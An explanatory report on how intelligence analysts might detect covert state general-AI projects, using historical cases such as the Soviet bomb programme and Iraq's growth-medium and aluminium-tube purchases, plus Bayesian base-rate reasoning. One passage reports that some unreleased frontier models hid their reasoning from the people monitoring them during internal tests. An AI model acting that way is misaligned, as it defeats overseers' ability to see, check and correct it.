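In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for new papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, and found none. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on the subject for two years. Flerov concluded that scientists there were secretly working on an atomic bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

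He was right about the Americans, and he hadn't needed access to their laboratories. An analyst who can't tell AI projects apart by their chips or papers might hope to do something similar by treating secrecy, unusual hiring or unexplained money as signs of a project's purpose.

### Why the missing papers gave the bomb away

Physicists in 1939 regarded publication as a duty. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, proposed keeping fission research quiet. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" Szilard and his friends still won promises of support from several American and British colleagues, but the plan collapsed when a French team decided to publish its results anyway.

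The Americans changed their minds in June 1940, as France was falling to the German army. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks his committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission and allowed only what it considered harmless.

While still at peace, a whole country stopped publishing on a subject that physicists had been racing to write about a year earlier. Few ordinary events could have caused that. The censorship protected important details. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor, and they withheld the result. German scientists reached the opposite conclusion and gave up on carbon. But a careful reader could tell from the missing papers that there was a secret, even though he could learn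 nothing about reactors from them.

But Flerov's reasoning was weaker than the story suggests. According to the Linda Hall Library, he thought the Germans were also building a bomb. German scientists had stopped publishing on fission and every other subject of possible military interest when the war began. They studied reactors, but their government essentially decided not to build a bomb. Most Soviet nuclear physicists had left the field in 1941 for more urgent war work, so an American applying Flerov's method to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have suspected a bomb project that did not yet exist.

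The letter may not have mattered much either. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and by then Soviet intelligence had much better evidence from a spy.

### How ordinary secrecy has become

Flerov's method would produce constant false alarms about AI companies today. Nolan (2026) cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, which says that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some generative AI papers to stop competitors from benefiting. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

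Other companies have also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was just under 41, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall may come from changes in the questions and the list of companies, but Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. In 2025, AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, withheld the number of operations used to train its model, which it had published in 2024.

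Companies disclose least about training data and training compute, which are what an analyst would most like to know. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave six of 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, no points for disclosing basic facts such as a model's size and design. Companies that let anyone download their models can still disclose little about how they made them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all do this, and they averaged only 30 on the index.

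Companies have ordinary reasons for secrecy. A training method that rivals don't know is worth money, and a company that lists its training data may give evidence to authors who want to sue it for copyright infringement. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

Some companies are open about their aim but have almost nothing else to show outsiders. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company is named after its aim, and it announced that it would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. It raised about $3 billion within a year. An analyst would be very suspicious of a laboratory that had received that much money from a rival state's ministry and had no products and hardly any publications.

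Leading companies also keep their best models to themselves, at least for a while. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than any they have released, and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. By late 2026, a hidden model much stronger than anything on the market was therefore weaker evidence of a covert project than it once would have been, because an ordinary company might have one that it couldn't make safe enough to release.

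### How a common sign loses its value

Suppose that 80 per cent of covert general-AI projects are secretive, meaning that they publish no technical details, and that only 5 per cent of ordinary projects are. The likelihood ratio is then 80 divided by 5, or 16. If ordinary companies become more guarded and their secretive share rises to 30 per cent, the ratio falls to 2.7, even though the covert projects haven't changed.

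The table shows what this would mean for an analyst watching 1,000 ordinary projects and five covert ones, four of which are secretive.

| Ordinary projects that are secretive | Likelihood ratio | Secretive ordinary projects | Covert share of all secretive projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 50 | 7.4% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 300 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 1 | 800 | 0.5% |

In the last row, the analyst would do no better by investigating secretive projects than by picking projects at random.

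Developers released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without their training code, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. Even if every covert project withheld its code, the likelihood ratio for missing code could be no higher than 95 divided by 80, or about 1.2. Missing code is therefore practically worthless as a sign of a covert project among developers of this kind.

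The comparison group matters a great deal, though. Companies produced more than 90 per cent of those notable models, so the figure is weak evidence about university laboratories, where withholding code may be much less common. Withholding code can therefore be stronger evidence of a covert project at a university than at a company. An organisation's own habits matter too. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index and xAI scored 14, so an analyst should be more surprised if IBM stops answering questions than if xAI does. But she shouldn't be too surprised, because Meta and Mistral both became much more secretive in a single year, and neither change needed a covert project to explain it.

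The ratio may well keep falling, since companies copy each other's caution and accusations of secret work give them another reason to say less.

### Researchers who move or disappear

Tracking specialists has helped to uncover secret projects before. After the Second World War the Soviet Union took about 200 Germans to work on uranium enrichment and other parts of its atomic project. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, Lowenhaupt's declassified CIA account, describes how traces of these scientists, combined with other information, helped to reveal what the Soviet programme was doing. One of them was Nikolaus Riehl, who had run a plant making uranium metal in Germany and then helped to run one in the Soviet Union. Very few employers needed someone with that experience, so his whereabouts revealed a good deal about the work being done there.

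A researcher who knows how to train large models could work for almost any technology company, and senior people often leave in groups. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three well-known colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left the company. DeepMind also moved most of the original authors to other projects within a year, some to its general-purpose Gemini models. If this had happened at a Chinese state laboratory, an American analyst might have concluded that the government was breaking up a biology team to staff a secret general-AI project. According to Nolan, people left DeepMind because of better offers, low morale, and shares in companies that were about to go public.

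Individual researchers can also stop publishing for mundane reasons. DeepMind has used contracts that keep some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Someone who waited out the year and then joined a laboratory with a six-month publication embargo could go 18 months without a new paper. CSET's list of indicators includes the "disappearance" of researchers, but a gap of that length could result from an ordinary change of job.

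The number of people who disappear would be more informative. Zeki Data, the firm whose figures Nolan uses, tracks 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies from public information alone. A covert project that took 50 of them would remove about 0.2 per cent, which nobody would notice amid normal turnover. A project that took 1,000 would remove nearly 5 per cent, and many of their former colleagues would wonder where they had gone. An analyst could make a similar count for another country and look for senior people who have left without any sign of a new employer, a start-up or retirement. A state could avoid these noticeable departures by training newcomers, but they would have less experience.

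Travel limits are hard to interpret. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American officials might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. Both fears apply to people whose work is entirely commercial, and the advice also covered other sensitive industries such as robotics. A restriction on famous executives therefore shows mainly that the state values the industry. Suddenly taking the passports of several dozen obscure researchers with no common employer would be more suspicious.

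Few teams combine neuroscientists with machine learning engineers. One that does might be pursuing the brain-like AI that Steven Byrnes expects, but most are probably doing medicine or ordinary science. Companies making implants for paralysed patients need both kinds of specialist. In China, the government openly encourages the combination. Hannas and colleagues point out that the state's 2017 AI plan lists brain-inspired research and devices that connect brains to computers as fields to develop.

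### Money without products

Investors now fund companies that spend heavily and sell nothing, which only governments and a few rich companies could once do for long. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, and the company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Zhipu's founder has told his staff to stop pursuing short-term income. If a laboratory has no products, its backers may simply expect a large reward later.

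Payments through shell companies also have a commercial explanation. Large firms often buy land under another name so that sellers don't raise the price and competitors don't learn their plans. The *Washington Post* reported in 2019 that Google had negotiated for a data centre in Texas through a company called Sharka LLC. A Chinese firm might use an intermediary to get around export controls on chips, which may be illegal but doesn't make the firm's research a general-AI project.

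State funding is weak evidence of intent, especially in China, where Hannas and colleagues call the state's involvement in AI "ubiquitous". If nearly every AI project has some public funding, an analyst learns very little from finding public money behind one, even when the money has passed through two or three intermediaries. She would need to know which part of the government provided it and what that part expected in return.

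Spending can also become conspicuous too late to be useful. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian David Holloway says the Soviet atomic project probably employed a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000, most of them in mining and construction. A budget analyst would have found little while the Soviet leadership was deciding how seriously to take the bomb. A covert AI project does not need mines, and it could hide much of its spending in an ordinary cloud company's budget.

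### Secrecy that commercial interest doesn't explain

Companies keep their methods secret but advertise their results, because results attract customers, investors and staff. Anthropic, for example, has not released the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, but it made the proof public. A six-month embargo also only delays a paper's publication.

Secrecy is more informative when a project gives up something a company would want in order to keep it. A laboratory gives up money and talent if it turns away customers, never publicizes its results and recruits only through personal contacts while buying more chips every year. It may have a good reason, but the reason probably isn't competition. The same reasoning suggests that the other signs also have rarer, more informative versions.

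| Common version | Rarer version that deserves a closer look |
|---|---|
| Researchers stop publishing valuable methods | They also stop publishing on subjects with no commercial value |
| A company delays releasing its best model | It conceals the model's existence from customers, investors and foreign regulators |
| Senior researchers leave together | No new employer, company or investor appears |
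| Well-known executives avoid foreign travel | Officials restrict a group of obscure specialists at the same time |
| A laboratory spends heavily without a product | It has no investors, and no plan to sell anything |

Two of these signs together are stronger evidence than either alone if they have separate causes. But a single order from a security ministry could stop a group from both publishing and travelling, so those two signs may amount to only one piece of evidence.

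The rarer versions help to separate a covert general-AI project from a company, but a classified army project would also show nearly all of them. To tell those two apart, the analyst needs evidence about the work itself, and the people hired may give a hint. A secret group that recruits experts in radar and satellite images is probably building a military tool. One that recruits people to train language models, build coding agents and automate AI research has a broader aim, though an army could want all of these for planning and logistics.

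Safety could become another innocent reason for costly secrecy. If Anthropic or OpenAI permanently kept its strongest models in-house for safety reasons, it would give up a great deal of revenue. So far, both have discussed the problem in public, which a covert project would be unlikely to do.

### What insiders can reveal

Someone inside a project may know what its directors are trying to build, which satellite photographs and employee lists can't show. In July 1941 the Maud report, written by a committee of British physicists, concluded that a bomb was possible and would take about 25 pounds of enriched uranium and perhaps two or three years. John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviets, almost certainly supplied the copy that reached Moscow in October, before Flerov's letter. The report explained why its scientists expected the project to succeed, whereas Flerov could infer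 from the missing papers only that a project existed.

The Soviets did nothing with the report at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap because the material from Cairncross's spy ring seemed too good. Stalin approved a research project in September 1942, after other information had arrived by a different route. When Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the project, read the report, he judged that very good physicists had written it. In a 1995 review for The New York Review of Books, Rudolf Peierls adds that Soviet scientists later rechecked everything in a spy's description of the American plutonium bomb because they couldn't be sure it was reliable.

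The Axios report is a modern example. Outsiders could guess from the mathematical proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic had strong unreleased models. More than two dozen sources also told Axios that the models were hard to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them. The number of sources makes the account more credible, although colleagues at the same company may repeat the same rumour. These sources were discussing companies that operate openly, whereas staff at a secret state project would risk prison or worse for speaking to a journalist.

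Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews in their scheme for checking international agreements. Both are fairly simple, have precedents and need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. For example, if each person who knows the secret has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, a project with 50 such people has about a 39 per cent chance of a leak that year. With 1,000 people, a leak is almost certain. Real chances would not be independent, since a state would choose loyal people and watch them, but the purpose of a large project would still be harder to keep secret.

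A covert AI project could limit the damage from leaks by telling most of its staff very little. Kurchatov gave his scientists results from Soviet spies without saying where they came from, and many believed another Soviet group had done the work. An engineer on a covert AI project might describe the chips and training data accurately while believing the model was for translation. The engineer's account would help an analyst reconstruct the work, but it would be poor evidence of what the directors wanted.

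AI researchers may have unusual reasons to talk. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their work. Some would respond to an appeal to help the West win the AI race. Others consider that race trivial compared with the danger AI poses to everyone, and would want to hear that only the United States can ensure AI is developed carefully and in line with human values. Mulligan also worries that intelligence officers know too little about AI to recognise a valuable remark.

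Mulligan also worries that people will invent reports. Someone with a plausible job title and a need for money can now use a language model to produce a steady supply of convincing false reports, supported by forged documents and photographs. A hidden general-AI project would be an attractive subject because foreign governments badly want to know about it and can't easily check. Lie detection won't solve the problem soon. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truthful people with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it to do worse elsewhere. Even at 98 per cent, if it erred equally often with both groups, it would wrongly accuse about 20 of every 1,000 honest employees.

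An analyst can test an informant's account by asking for details that she can check against evidence he hasn't seen. If he gives the dates of a large training run at a particular site, she can compare them with unpublished satellite measurements of the site's heat. If they match, he probably knows something about the site, though even a real employee could still be lying about what the model is for. Informants can also help clear a project. If several people from a guarded computing hall independently describe the same narrow image-recognition work, and the details she checks are correct, she has better grounds for dropping the case than she could get from outside.

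## Testing the innocent explanation

An analyst may flag a project because of its chips, its missing papers or the people it hires. Each of these signs has ordinary causes, so collecting more of them won't settle much. She needs to test those causes. She can list every innocent explanation she can think of alongside the guilty one, work out what she would expect to see if each were true, and look for evidence that would fit some explanations but not others.

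### Heuer's method and how well it works

Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, turned this idea into a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses, which he described in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). First, a group of analysts with different outlooks suggests possible explanations, because people are poor at thinking of them all and can't choose one they never considered. The analysts then list the evidence and draw a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. They work along each row, judging how well that piece of evidence fits each hypothesis.

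Heuer calls the usefulness of a piece of evidence its "diagnosticity". Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well has a likelihood ratio of one, so it doesn't help show which is true. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH part 1)*, a guide for computer-security staff, tells them to delete such evidence from the grid. It then tells them to try to disprove each hypothesis, instead of gathering support for a favourite, and to check whether their conclusion depends on a few critical items that might be wrong.

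Experiments on this method are discouraging. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave a probability task to analysts who had just learned the method and to others from the same cohort who hadn't. The trained analysts were better at recognising useful information, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent with one another. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts helped much more, reducing the error by 61 per cent.

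Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, studied how fifty analysts worked, apparently the same fifty. Those assigned to the method didn't follow all its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what you already believe, was mixed. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested the method on 227 people with evidence of varying reliability, and again it brought no improvement.

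These results are a good reason not to read probabilities off the grid. They are weaker evidence on whether the grid helps an analyst decide what to look for next, because the participants received their hypotheses and evidence ready-made. In real investigations, analysts often have yet to collect the decisive fact.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

In 1988 an Iraqi state purchasing agency imported nearly 39,000 kg of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq later told UN weapons inspectors that hospitals needed it to diagnose infections. A country could reasonably buy growth medium for that purpose, but a factory making anthrax would need it too.

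In an April report, the United Nations (1995) compared the order with its declared purpose. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the agency had bought enough for at least 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five. Other details were wrong too:

- **Packaging.** Medium spoils quickly once someone opens the package, so hospitals normally get it in packs of up to 1 kg. These supplies came in drums of 25 to 100 kg.
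- **Type.** The agency had bought only a few of the types that hospitals need, and not the ones they use most. The types it did buy were suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin.
- **Other orders.** The health ministry kept buying its usual small quantities. It ordered a few kilograms of two media only months after the agency had bought 2¼ tons of the same ones.

Iraq replied that the order had been a one-off mistake. The inspectors could test this innocent explanation in the same way too. If it were true, there should have been no more large orders, but they found evidence of more in 1989 and 1990.

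They could also account for only about 22 tonnes of the medium. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to regional hospitals, where after the Gulf War rioters had destroyed them and the paperwork. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

The inspectors applied the same test to buildings and machines. Iraq described its Al Hakam plant as an animal feed factory, but the design included costly air filters useful for work with infectious agents. Iraq also said that a spray dryer was for making biological pesticides, but the dryer could produce particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, a size suited to spreading a biological weapon and not to pesticides.

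The inspectors told Iraq their suspicions in February 1995, and Iraq denied everything. On 1 July it admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme but said that it had never put the agents into weapons. On 17 August it admitted that it had weaponised them. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995), it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

The growth medium was not the only factor. FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program* describes a review of all the inspectors' data in autumn 1994, followed by interviews with more than 50 Iraqis. Iraq was also bargaining for an end to sanctions, and the August admission came only after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The April report concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used the materials for weapons, which was about as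 much as purchases could prove.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a strong aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium at high speed to concentrate the part needed for a bomb. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear laboratories, thought they were more likely meant for the bodies of 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

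The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, describes the argument that followed. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) sided with the CIA. The National Ground Intelligence Center, the army's experts on conventional weapons, did too, and called the tubes a poor choice for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed with the DOE. In a joint estimate in October 2002, most agencies held that the tubes were "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme.

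Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme since 1991. Most of the facts in the table below were available before the war, and many appear in DOE's *Iraq* (2002), a technical note dated 13 September.

| Feature of the tubes | As rocket bodies | As centrifuge parts |
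|---|---|---|
| Alloy | The same as in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996 | Usable |
| Dimensions | Exactly those of the declared rockets | Too narrow and too thick-walled to work well |
| Testing | Iraq tested them under internal pressure, which is typical for rockets | Engineers would normally spin them |
| Coating | Standard protection | Unnecessary, and possibly a nuisance |
| Precision | Higher than rockets need | Lower than centrifuges normally need |
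| Quantity | Iraq had held more than 66,000 such tubes in 1996 | Enough for at least 100,000 machines, when 10,000 to 14,000 could supply a bomb a year |

The number of aluminum tubes Iraq sought should have troubled anyone who believed they were for centrifuges, because each centrifuge also needs bearings and end caps, and no intelligence showed Iraq trying to buy these in the tens of thousands.

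The precision Iraq demanded in the tubes was the best argument against the rocket explanation. The DOE answered that inexperienced engineers copying a foreign design often ask for more precision than they need. The Survey Group later heard much the same from Iraqis, some of whom had tightened the specifications partly to look effective to a demanding boss. Analysts testing an innocent explanation tend to assume the people involved are competent, so they reject it when they find waste or muddle. Even the rocket explanation, which was correct, didn't fit all the evidence, since Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories while it sought high-precision ones abroad.

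### Why the same test worked once and failed once

In 1995 the inspectors asked whether Iraq's purchase of growth medium suited the hospital use it had declared. In 2002 the CIA put most weight on whether the tubes could serve a forbidden purpose. Every agency agreed that they could, just as the growth medium could have been used in hospitals, but this did not show whether the tubes suited that purpose better than an innocent one.

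The CIA also chose not to get the information that would have helped most, the exact specifications of the Medusa, an Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied. A CIA officer suggested getting them, but in early September 2002 the agency refused on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. The army's rocket analysts had not looked up Iraq's own rocket either. They thought the tube walls were too thick for a rocket and did not know that Iraq's declared rockets had walls of the same thickness, although the DOE had published this in August 2001.

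Access explains some of the difference. Inspectors in 1995 could visit sites, demand records and question staff, while no inspectors worked in Iraq between 1998 and late 2002. But the crucial comparison required only old declarations and a rocket specification. When IAEA inspectors returned, they checked the rocket explanation on site, and the IAEA's director reported in March 2003 that he had no evidence of any other use. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* quotes a Senate committee's later finding that the information available to the intelligence agencies had pointed to rockets.

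The growth-medium case was also unusually easy, because a 195-fold excess is hard to dispute. It still contributed to a later mistake. In 1998 FAS judged from the inspectors' evidence that parts of the biological programme had probably survived, but the Survey Group found that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Although the missing 17 tonnes were good evidence that Iraq had lied about 1988, they showed little about what it still had ten years later.

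### Errors that spoil the test

The CIA called Iraq's claim about rockets a "cover story" and attributed the shortage of information about Iraq's programmes partly to successful hiding. As with Xiamen University, nothing could then count against the suspicion, because a denial, a confession and silence all seemed to support it.

Understandably, the analysts didn't want to be fooled again. After the Gulf War they had discovered that Iraq had hidden a far larger nuclear programme than they had suspected. But missing evidence suggests concealment only when an innocent project would have left that evidence behind. A company that claims to sell a translation service should have customers, so finding none would be some evidence that the service is a cover.

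A second error is to count votes without asking who knows the subject. At the meeting that settled the October 2002 estimate, the CIA and DIA had the support of two agencies with no special knowledge of metal tubes, one that intercepts communications and one that studies satellite images. The DOE, which had the country's leading nuclear specialists, lost the vote four to two.

Experts can still be wrong, though. The army's analysts specialised in the right field but were wrong because they hadn't checked. The DOE was right about the tubes but still concluded that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, partly because of a report about uranium from Niger. Its analyst at the meeting later conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny the revival. Only the State Department's bureau disagreed with both the claim about the tubes and the claim that the programme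 had been revived. This is a reason to ask each specialist which measurements he has compared, as well as what he thinks.

The Niger story came from three reports by one foreign intelligence service, and all three relied on forged papers. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The claim that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon factories rested almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. Another country's service was questioning him and would not let the Americans meet him. He had made the story up, but American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

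Critics point out that Heuer's grid encourages analysts to judge each row separately, without asking whether several rows depend on the same source. A hundred reports from one man count as only one piece of evidence. Similarly, ten news articles about a suspicious data centre may all be based on one blog post. An analyst can reduce the problem by tracing each item to the person or document it came from before she gives it a row.

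### A weather institute with 3,000 chips

A weather-modelling institute in a rival state might have 3,000 AI chips and say it uses them to train and run forecasting models. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier calculations, the institute could perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold Anthropic has recommended for regulating developers, in about 97 days. This gives the analyst some reason to look more closely.

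She first compares the number of chips with what their declared purpose requires. According to the institute's papers, its largest model trained on 256 chips for 20 days. She generously assumes that it trains 40 models of this size a year, which would occupy about 560 chips on average, and that daily forecasts take another 300. The weather work then needs about 860 chips, leaving 2,140 unexplained.

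The institute has about 3.5 times as many chips as it seems to need, which is far less striking than 195 times. Organisations buy computers for busy periods and future growth, and an official may have had money left in the budget. The excess makes it less likely that all the chips are used for weather work, but it doesn't show what else they are used for.

The analyst considers four explanations and has five pieces of evidence.

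| Evidence | Weather models only | Rented capacity | Classified narrow military work | Covert general AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute has 3,000 AI chips | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | None |
| It bars foreigners from the computing hall | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Almost none |
| Its weather work needs about 860 chips | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits | Fits | Some, against weather alone |
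| Invoices to 14 companies cover the use of 1,500 chips | Conflicts | Expected | Fits only if the work is small or the invoices are false | Fits only if the work is small or the invoices are false | High, if they are genuine |
| It has hired eight language-model engineers | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits | Expected | Slight |

She can now ignore the first two rows, which probably drew her attention to the institute. The new engineers could have an innocent explanation, even though they look like the most incriminating evidence. Companies that rent chips often want help with language models, and an army might want a model to sort its reports. The invoices are the most useful evidence for telling the explanations apart.

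The four explanations can also be true together. The institute could forecast the weather, rent out half its chips and lend the rest to the army. If the invoices are genuine, only 640 chips remain unexplained. These would need about 15 months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than 12 years to perform 10²⁶. Work on that scale would be hard to call a serious attempt at general AI unless the team had a method that needed much less computing.

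If the invoices are false, a hidden team could have all 2,140 chips, enough for 10²⁵ operations in about four and a half months. Her conclusion therefore depends mainly on one set of documents, and Iraq's hospital papers are a reminder that documents can be fakes. So she should start with the customers, and then look for other facts on which the explanations disagree:

- **Rented capacity:** the 14 companies have staff, offices and products that need this much computing, and their own accounts show the payments.
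- **Classified narrow military work:** the institute buys labelled pictures of vehicles, or recruits people who know radar or missiles.
- **Covert general AI:** nearly all the chips work on one job for months, even though the institute has to turn away paying customers.
- **Weather models only:** the invoices turn out to be a misunderstanding, and much more detailed forecasts appear within a year or so.

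She should ask a weather modeller whether 40 large training runs a year is a sensible estimate, and someone who runs a cloud business whether the invoices look normal. Neither needs to be an expert on general AI.

She should be careful with any version of the covert explanation in which the institute's managers are skilled enough to fake anything. No evidence can conflict with it, so a method that favours the explanation with the fewest conflicts will always choose it. As with Xiamen, she should decide beforehand what would change her mind. The deception would require 14 false companies with plausible staff, products and bank records, or real companies willing to lie. If she checks ten of the companies and each has engineers who can describe what they ran on the institute's chips, she should accept that most of the invoices are real. She would still not know what the last 640 chips were doing,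 but an army image project or a half-empty computer hall would explain them at least as well as a covert attempt at general AI.

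## Combining weak signs and counting the false alarms

The weather institute was a single suspect. An analyst watching a whole country first has to pick suspects out of thousands of organisations, using signs that are each fairly weak. She needs a way to combine the signs and to estimate how many flagged organisations will be innocent.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Bayes' rule gives the new odds when evidence arrives:

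- Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives the example of a foreign army moving troops to a border. If an analyst thinks this is twice as likely before a war as at other times, the odds of war double. Zlotnick took part in CIA trials of Bayes' rule in which analysts judged only the likelihood ratios and a machine multiplied them. Some psychologists had found that people judge one piece of evidence better than many pieces together.

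### Two covert projects among 20,000 organisations

Suppose a country has 20,000 organisations that train models, and two of them run covert general-AI projects. An analyst looks for three signs. All the numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| Sign | Covert projects that show it | Ordinary organisations that show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More AI chips than its known work needs | 90% | 1% | 90 |
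| Researchers who have stopped publishing | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| A guarded building | 70% | 7% | 10 |

She starts with the chips, drops every organisation that doesn't show that sign, then does the same with the papers and the buildings. For now, we assume the signs are independent, so an ordinary organisation with too many chips is no more likely than any other to have a guarded building.

| Signs required | Covert projects left | Ordinary organisations left | Share of flags that are right |
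|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 19,998 | 0.01% |
| Chips | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
| Chips and papers | 1.44 | 10 | 13% |
| Chips, papers and building | 1.01 | 0.7 | 59% |

The fractions are averages over many imaginary countries like this one. Calculating with odds gives the same answer. The odds start at about 1 to 10,000, and multiplying them by 90, 16 and 10 brings them to about 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of 59 per cent.

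The chip check is very good by most standards, yet more than 99 per cent of its flags are wrong. The fact that only 1 per cent of ordinary organisations show this sign does not make a flagged organisation 99 per cent certain to be guilty. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes the same mistake with software that detects AI-written essays. If 100 of 10,000 essays come from AI, a detector that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others produces 95 correct flags and 495 false ones.

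Forensic DNA matching is reliable even when the base rate is very low, because chance matches are so rare. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) puts the probability of a chance match at around one in a trillion. No known sign of a covert AI project has a false-alarm rate anywhere near that low.

Each check also discards some covert projects, and by the end the analyst has lost about half of them along with nearly all the ordinary organisations. The check on buildings removes about nine ordinary organisations and 0.43 of a covert project, so an organisation that fails only this check still has about a 4 per cent chance of being covert. That is hundreds of times the base rate, so she shouldn't treat the organisation as cleared.

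She could instead flag any organisation that shows at least two of the three signs. This rule would catch 90 per cent of covert projects, the same share as the chip check alone, with about 93 false alarms instead of 200. But only 2 per cent of its flags would be right. Which rule is better depends on what she does with a flag. She could tolerate 93 false alarms if each led to an afternoon's reading, but not if each led to an accusation.

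### Ten times more or fewer covert projects

Nobody knows how many covert projects exist, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with other base rates.

| Covert projects among the 20,000 | Flags right after chips | After chips and papers | After all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 59% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 13% | 59% |
| 0.2 (a one in five chance that there is one) | 0.09% | 1.4% | 13% |

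An organisation that shows the same three signs is almost certainly running a covert project in the top row but probably isn't in the bottom one. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact and error rate and still reach different verdicts, because one thinks covert projects are a hundred times more common than the other does.

The base rate may also fall as smaller sites become worth checking. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that there are many more of them. The bottom row shows the answers if the list grew to 200,000 organisations but still had the same two covert projects on it.

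### When signs share a cause

The 59 per cent figure assumes that the observations are independent. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) explains that likelihood ratios multiply only when the observations are independent within each group, covert projects and ordinary organisations, considered separately.

Missing papers and guarded buildings almost certainly fail this test, because confidential work of any kind tends to involve both. If every organisation that stops publishing also has a guarded building, the two count as one sign, and the analyst's confidence stays at 13 per cent instead of rising to 59 per cent.

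Real signs are more likely to partly overlap. Suppose half of the ordinary organisations that have stopped publishing also have guarded buildings, compared with 85 per cent of the covert ones. The likelihood ratio for a guarded building is then 1.7 instead of 10, and the final figure is about 20 per cent.

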